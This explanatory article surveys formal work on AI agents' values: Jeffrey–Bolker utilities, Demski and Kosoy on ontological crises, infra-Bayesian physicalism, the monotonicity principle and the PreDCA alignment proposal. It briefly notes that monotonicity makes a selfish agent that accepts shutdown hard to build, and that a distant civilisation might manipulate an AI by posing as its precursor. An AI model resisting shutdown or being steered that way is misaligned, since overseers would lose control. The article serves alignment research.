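Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework starts from events, such as "it rains tomorrow", which can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". Each event has a probability and a value. A complete world would be an event that settles every question. The axioms assume no such event exists, because one can always add more detail.

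The values have to fit together. If *X* and *Y* cannot both happen, the value of "*X* or *Y*" is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities:

$$U(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,U(X) + P(Y)\,U(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}$$

For example, suppose you are going on a picnic tomorrow and value it as follows:

| Event | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Picnic | 1 | 8 |
| Picnic in the rain | 0.2 | 0 |
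| Dry picnic | 0.8 | 10 |
| Dry and windy | 0.2 | 7 |
| Dry and calm | 0.6 | 11 |
| Dry, calm, even number of atoms in the blanket | 0.3 | 11 |
| Dry, calm, odd number of atoms in the blanket | 0.3 | 11 |

The value of the dry picnic is (0.2 × 7 + 0.6 × 11)/0.8 = 10, and the value of the picnic as a whole is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. Someone who had never heard of atoms could fill in the first five rows. Learning about atoms adds two rows and leaves the others unchanged, and a theory of quarks could add more below those.

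So a discovery in physics need not make the old values undefined, but the framework doesn't determine the new ones. For example, values of 13 and 9 in the last two rows would also average 11. Colthurst imposed the same condition on new utility functions in 2013 and needed further criteria, such as continuity and simplicity, to choose among them.

The case of souls shows another limit of the averaging rule. Suppose a believer gives "this body has a soul" a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10, and "this body has no soul" a probability of 0.1 and a value of 2. A body then has a value of 9.2. If the believer becomes certain that there are no souls, the value falls to 2 and the believer can go on making decisions. But this works only because the believer had already put a value on soulless bodies. The rule places no constraint on the value of an event with zero probability, so it would not help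 someone who had never doubted that souls exist.

### Updating a value without computing it

Demski argued that an agent only has to update its expectations, even if no program could compute the utility of a complete history. Suppose an agent thinks it will first press the button on day 1 with probability 1/4, on day 2 with probability 1/8, and so on, leaving a probability of 1/2 that it never will. After *n* days without a press, the probability that it ever presses the button falls to 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). Its expected utility is 0 at first, −3.3 after one day and −9.98 after ten. Pressing the button guarantees 10, so the agent presses it at once.

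Kosoy was not convinced that this works in general. In her example, someone picks a random program at the beginning of time, and the agent presses the button on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. A computer can easily generate histories with the right probabilities, but the probability that the agent ever presses the button is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. Demski's method therefore depends on the agent having convenient beliefs. Kosoy also thought such goals were poorly motivated, because an agent with one may have no best policy.

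Demski preferred to base the agent on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that Garrabrant and others published in 2016. The agent may revise its expectations in any way, as long as no easily computed betting strategy can exploit them without limit. It then has no utility function, only a quantity whose value it keeps estimating. If waiting has some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it will press it eventually. Demski accepted that people might strongly object to this behaviour, even though the belief would be coherent. He left open how people could teach a system to avoid it.

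One commenter thought Demski had chosen a bad model. The commenter argued that if only the button matters, two worlds are enough, one in which the agent presses it and one in which it never does, and the utility function is trivial to compute. Demski replied that an agent can only observe whether it presses the button on a particular day, and that two worlds are too few to represent those observations.

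Readers also disagreed about whether the framework describes human thought. One reported judging an action by estimating how likely and how good its consequences were, and felt that the framework wrongly implied that this never happens. Another noticed no separation between beliefs and values while choosing between a video game, work and playing the piano.

### Leaving the fine detail open

Kosoy agreed that an agent should not have to know microscopic physics from the start, but she saw no need to give up utility functions. In her view, one can define the function on a coarse description of the world, such as one in terms of people. Microscopic physics is then a more detailed account of how this coarse world behaves.

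The coarse description contains no information about electrons. Kosoy represented this gap with what economists call Knightian uncertainty. The agent considers a set of probability distributions, judges none of them more likely than the others, and plans for the worst case.

Demski worried that such an agent would be too cautious. He thought that if people reasoned this way with their intuitive physics, they would fear that any experiment that created strange conditions might destroy the world. Kosoy's answer, which satisfied Demski, was that the agent starts with many detailed hypotheses, each filling in part of what the coarse description leaves open, and can learn which fit the evidence.

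Demski still doubted that human values belong to any single ontology, even a coarse one. He imagined someone who wants to reconcile classical economics with a hippie outlook. In the economic outlook, only individuals have utility, they value only their own pleasure, and the market sets the exchange rate between one person's utility and another's. In the hippie outlook, people and things have good or bad energy, and people can be on the same wavelength. Averaging the two won't work, and neither will keeping only what they have in common, because they mostly concern different things. Combining them takes philosophical work, and Demski saw no reason to assume that this work ever ends. He therefore wanted a theory in which an agent can have preferences before anyone has settled on a final set of entities for them to be about.

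Kosoy replied that he was mixing up the question of what preferences an ideal agent can have with the question of what preferences people have. She thought her approach answered the first at least approximately. People are only partly coherent, and she saw no reason to expect a natural mathematical theory to reconcile economists with hippies. She suggested treating human preferences as changing over time, with an AI learning how they change.

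If Demski is right, Dai's plan to translate human preferences once and for all has no natural end point. Kosoy's answer allows values to keep changing, but someone must still decide whether the AI should serve the values its user has now or those it predicts the user will have later.

Demski had also asked about people who value beautiful things that nobody will ever see. Kosoy found this preference ill-defined because it is unclear what counts as a "thing" or what it means for one to exist. But she could imagine preferring that certain computations have certain results. Her next theory based every goal on computations.

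### Why not a map from physics to values?

In 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel published *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory for agents that regard themselves as part of the physical world. They contrasted it with AIXI, which models the world as whatever produces its inputs. The laws of physics don't refer to the agent's camera, so a hypothesis for AIXI needs bridge rules, which specify how to read the camera's pixels off the physical state and how the agent's outputs change that state.

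Bridge rules make some absurd hypotheses look plausible. "Every pixel is black" is a short description of an input, so a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black is only slightly longer than one in which they stay the same. An agent like AIXI would have to take seriously the possibility that covering its camera with a towel changes the laws of physics. Describing the same event in terms of particles would take an enormous number of bits.

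Kosoy and Appel considered giving each physical theory a map to the ontology of the agent's goal, much as de Blanc had. They rejected the idea because such a map is also a bridge rule. A paperclip maximiser would have to consider a hypothesis in which the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, doubles if all the paperclips are red. A distant civilisation that wanted to influence the agent could also arrange its own universe so that paperclips could be found there with a very short map.

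Some work in this period defined value in terms of the computations that physical processes carry out, instead of complete worlds. The agent's goal then keeps the same ontology even if each physical theory has a different one.

### How to tell which programs are running

An agent of this kind is uncertain about both the physical world and the outputs of programs. A computational universe is a complete list of outputs, one for each program. One list might give 63 for 7 × 9, and another might give 16. Only one list is correct, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know which. A hypothesis specifies which combinations of a computational universe γ and a physical state φ are possible.

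The hypothesis represents the agent's uncertainty using infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel had developed earlier. Kosoy explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), that they designed it for learners that cannot assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. A belief is a set of probability distributions, as in her exchange with Demski, and the agent chooses the policy whose worst expected result across that set is best.

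The bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and works out which programs are running. It adds a third item, α, which is the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. If every list in α gives the same output for some program, the physical world settles that output, and the theory counts the program as running. When nothing is random, the rule is that a triple (γ, α, φ) is allowed if γ belongs to α and

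$$(\gamma', \varphi) \text{ is possible for every } \gamma' \text{ in } \alpha$$

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0. If the lamp is on, the output cannot be 0, so α can contain only lists with an output of 1, and the program is running. If the lamp would be on regardless of the output, α can contain both kinds of list, and nothing shows that the program is running.

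Some cases fall in between. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.3 if the output is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", or 0.4 in total. Kosoy and Appel proved that the program then has at most a 0.4 probability of not running.

The rule depends on what the physical world would be like if the program's output were different, so it needs hypotheses that leave the output open. If an agent is already certain of the output, every list in α contains it, and the program counts as running regardless of the physical state. This could suggest that "running" describes the agent's knowledge and not the world. Kosoy and Appel replied that the agent is part of the world, so once it has learned a fact, the world contains a record of that fact. They suggested that rational agents might therefore agree about what is running,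 but left this for later work.

### The same goal under two theories of physics

A loss function is a utility function with its sign reversed, so lower numbers are better. One program might compute whether a certain cell is live a few steps after a glider starts moving. An agent's loss could be 0 if this program runs and 1 if it does not.

| Theory | World if the output is 0 | World if the output is 1 | Does the world settle the output? | Loss |
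|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world is a grid of cells | Cell dead | Cell live | Yes | 0 |
| Particles, with a computer running the Game of Life | Low charge in a memory chip | High charge | Yes | 0 |
| Particles, with the computer switched off | Low charge | Low charge | No | 1 |

If the agent believes in the grid and then discovers particles, its loss function does not change, because the function is not defined in terms of cells or charges. The agent now has a reason to switch the computer on, without being told that a pattern of charges in a memory chip can be a glider. It needs to know that the charge depends on what the rules of the game imply, but it would have to learn that anyway to predict what the computer will do.

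Kosoy and Appel's full construction covers whole patches of the grid through time. A patch must include all the earlier cells that influenced any cell in it. A history of the patch is real if the world runs the computation that determines each of its cells.

This also removes one weakness of Kosoy's earlier constructions. Under ontology decoupling, a short program that writes gliders whenever the agent raises its left hand could give the agent a reason to raise that hand. The new theory rules this out, because the hand's position would be the same whatever the rules of the Game of Life implied.

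A reader asked how physical states help solve the ontology problem, given that the agent discards them before computing its loss. Kosoy answered that the theory solves the problem by asserting that facts about computations are the correct ontology. Goals from other ontologies can then be translated into this one using existing techniques.

For a diamond maximiser, the designers choose a theory of physics in which diamonds can be defined, such as classical chemistry or nonrelativistic quantum mechanics. A history full of diamonds is real if the world runs the simulation of that theory which produces the history. Kosoy and Appel thought the same method could handle human preferences by replacing chemistry with the theory of people implicit in our brains.

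Such translations are harder than the one for gliders. Real carbon atoms obey nonrelativistic quantum mechanics only approximately, so they may not determine the exact output of a program that simulates it. Kosoy and Appel let a theory leave parts of its dynamics unspecified, which allows for some mismatch. If the designers leave too little unspecified, real diamonds won't count as diamonds, and if they leave too much unspecified, other things will. Designers would face the same choice with a theory of people, which would be much vaguer. Kosoy and Appel also did not know how to treat theories that involve chance.

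### Where the agent is, and what it controls

In 2015, Kosoy had promised to explain how an agent locates itself in a world of particles. Here the agent is a program, so it exists wherever the physical world determines what its source code outputs. A hypothesis may contain no copies of the agent, one, or many. Hypotheses with no copies have little influence on the agent's choices, and the same is true of hypotheses with so many copies that everything happens whatever the agent does. Dai had dealt with Mijic's structure in the same way.

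Kosoy and Appel departed from updateless decision theory on one point. An updateless agent takes responsibility for every copy that runs its code, including copies given false memories. Kosoy and Appel objected that an agent cannot learn unless it can trust its memory. Their agent takes responsibility for an action only if the world has also run its code on all the earlier stages of the history it remembers.

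The theory also differs from Garrabrant's view that one can care about a civilisation in the Game of Life whether or not anyone runs it. A physicalist agent considers every kind of physics, but a civilisation normally matters to it only if something physical carries out the computation, whether in a brain, a supercomputer or the agent's own reasoning. An agent that cares about people must therefore care about any people it simulates in enough detail while thinking.

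### More computation is never worse

The bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that one is not, because a closer look at the world might always reveal small features that depend on further computations. Since the agent prepares for the worst, this uncertainty affects which preferences it can have.

Suppose the designers want the agent to prevent torture. The agent judges each action by the worst case its beliefs allow, which is always that the torture is already running somewhere too small to see. No action changes that worst case, so the agent has no reason to prevent anything. If the designers want people to eat ice cream, the worst case is that nobody is eating any, and the agent can improve on that. One critic remarked that such an agent assumes torture, but not ice cream, is present at the scale of quarks.

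In general, if *R* is the set of programs that are certainly running, the agent behaves as though its loss were

$$\bar{L}(R) = \max_{R' \supseteq R} L(R')$$

This is the highest loss for *R* or any larger set. Kosoy explained the effect with an agent that cares only about being in a red room or a green room. Suppose the designers want it to enjoy green rooms and hate red ones:

| Experiences that are certainly running | Loss the designers want | Loss that guides the agent |
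|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red only | 1 | 1 |
| Green only | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent still seeks green rooms but no longer dislikes red ones. It is indifferent between a red room and no experience, and doesn't mind adding a red room to a green one.

Kosoy and Appel called this constraint the monotonicity principle. It implies that a selfish agent must regard death as the worst possible outcome and can never be worse off for having another copy. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and creating another, disconnected world can never do harm. Readers pointed out that people can easily imagine fates worse than death. The principle is also a problem for building a selfish agent that lets people shut it down.

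Kosoy and Appel agreed that this was odd, and listed four possible responses, starting with the one they found most plausible:

1. Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people are not perfect physicalists, because evolution never required them to be. We may need a separate theory of agents that treat their own viewpoint as special while living in a physical world.
2. Something is wrong with the theory.
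3. An agent can never be certain that death is final, since it has never died before. Someone who seems to prefer death to suffering may really be giving some probability to an afterlife.
4. We should accept the consequences.

Kosoy and Appel also estimated how much harm the principle would do if an AI adopted a person's values in this form. They expected the result to be close to the best possible in most situations. The AI would choose badly if its only options were the destruction of everything and something even worse, but something must already have gone terribly wrong for it to face that choice. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them bad, as long as one was good. They thought the AI would usually have no incentive to do this, but conceded that they might have overlooked other failures.

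About a year later, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

### Removing the constraint

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the monotonicity principle by changing the bridge transform. The original version, which the post calls liberal, keeps every possibility in which additional programs are running. The new conservative version starts from the possibilities with as few running programs as the agent's beliefs allow. If nothing in the agent's physical theory depends on a program's output, the agent assumes the program is not running. In the rooms example, the agent can then follow the losses in the middle column, including the aversion to red.

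An agent still cannot assume that a program isn't running just because this would be convenient. The post requires that if a hypothesis leaves no uncertainty about a program's output, the world runs that program somewhere. If 7 × 9 ran nowhere, nobody could ever multiply the numbers on a working calculator or in their head, or arrange 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

The change lets an agent avoid harming the people it simulates. If it wants to know how someone would react to a terrible experience, it can estimate the reaction without computing it in full. Under the monotonicity principle, the agent would have had no reason to avoid the full computation.

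Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021 and expected it to impair learning in some way. Under the liberal transform, a more detailed theory of physics can only add to the programs that are certainly running, so the agent's loss can only fall. Under the conservative one, such a theory may reveal suffering the agent had assumed was absent, and its loss may rise. That seems right, since people would also regard such a discovery as bad news, but it makes the agent's judgement depend on how closely it has examined the world. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that applying the new transform twice gives the same result as applying it once, which is some evidence that the definition is consistent but doesn't show that an agent can learn well with it.

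### Universal agents with other goals

Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI still assigns utilities to whole histories of actions and observations, the approach that Kosoy and Appel wanted to replace. Like the original AIXI, it therefore never has an ontological crisis.

De Blanc's objection to AIXI still applies. The agent has to value two worlds equally if they produce the same history, even if people suffer out of its sight in one of them. The pessimistic option for handling programs that stop printing resembles infra-Bayesianism, which also plans for the worst case.

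Using histories also makes it hard to say when two agents have the same goal. If one agent has a camera and wheels and the other has a microphone and an arm, their utility functions apply to different sets of histories. All physicalist agents have loss functions on the same domain, so two of them have the same goal if their loss functions are identical. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* argues that we need such a definition even to state the problem of aligning an AI with a person.

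Kosoy and Appel found no obvious physicalist counterpart of AIXI. The agent in their theory has to be one of the programs, whereas no program can compute AIXI. They therefore measured how close a program comes to the ideal. Let *L(π)* be the expected loss of a policy π, and let *L(G)* be that of the policy that program *G* actually follows. The intelligence of *G* with respect to this loss function is in effect

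$$g(G) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi}\big[\,L(\pi) \le L(G)\,\big]$$

where a fixed distribution, which could favour simple policies, supplies π. If one policy in 1,024 does at least as well as *G*, then *G* has an intelligence of 10 bits. Kosoy and Appel expected that programs with arbitrarily high intelligence exist, since a program can use its own source code to evaluate policies and search for a good one by brute force.

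### Reading a person's values off their behaviour

One can also use this measure in reverse, to infer which loss function a given program seems to be minimising. Kosoy based an AI alignment proposal on this idea, which she first called PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance") and later renamed physicalist superimitation.

The AI first works out which programs the universe is running. It then looks for its precursors, agents that could have prevented the AI from running by acting differently. The user is one of them, because the user could have decided not to switch the AI on. So are many other people, such as the user's parents, so the AI has to classify the precursors to decide whom to help. Finally, it infers that person's loss function and adopts it.

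For the inference, Kosoy prefers loss functions that are simple and that the person serves much better than a random policy would. If *K(L)* is the length in bits of the shortest program for a loss function *L*, its weight is in effect proportional to

$$2^{\,g(G \mid L) - K(L)}$$

where *g(G | L)* is the person's intelligence with respect to *L*. Suppose there are three candidates:

| Candidate goal | Length in bits | Intelligence in bits | Difference |
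|---|---|---|---|
| Anything is fine | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Keep the family fed | 100 | 130 | 30 |
| Perform exactly the actions this person performed | 410 | 400 | −10 |

Every policy satisfies the goal in the top row, so the person's behaviour provides no evidence for it. Almost no other policy would satisfy the goal in the bottom row, but that goal takes too many bits to describe. "Keep the family fed" therefore gets by far the most weight. Oesterheld reasoned similarly when he used Bayes' theorem in 2015, but he applied it to every structure in the universe, including empty blocks of cells.

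The AI and the user have different bodies and senses, but this doesn't matter, because the inferred loss function concerns only computations. Nobody has to write a definition of a person either. Instead, the method would have to discover the theory of people implicit in the user's brain, as part of the loss function that best explains the user's behaviour.

This is hard for one formula to do, because people often fail to pursue what they value. If someone wants to exercise but watches television every evening, a loss function that favours television might get more weight than one that favours exercise. It is also unclear which program is the user. A brain changes every day, and Kosoy herself had told Demski that human preferences change over time, so the program the AI identifies may represent the user on only one day.

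A distant civilisation that simulates the AI is still a threat, since it could make itself one of the AI's precursors. Kosoy and Appel argued that a physicalist agent is less exposed to such attacks. Against AIXI, the attacker gains an enormous advantage by offering simpler bridge rules than the real world does. A physicalist hypothesis has no bridge rules, so the attacker's hypothesis is not necessarily much more probable than the true one. They hoped this would allow a defence in which the agent acts only when its plausible hypotheses agree.

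In her review a year after the 2021 paper, Kosoy called PreDCA the most promising direction she knew for solving the alignment problem. But the critic who made the remark about quarks saw monotonicity as a reason not to build an AI that pursues a utility function based on so many philosophical assumptions.
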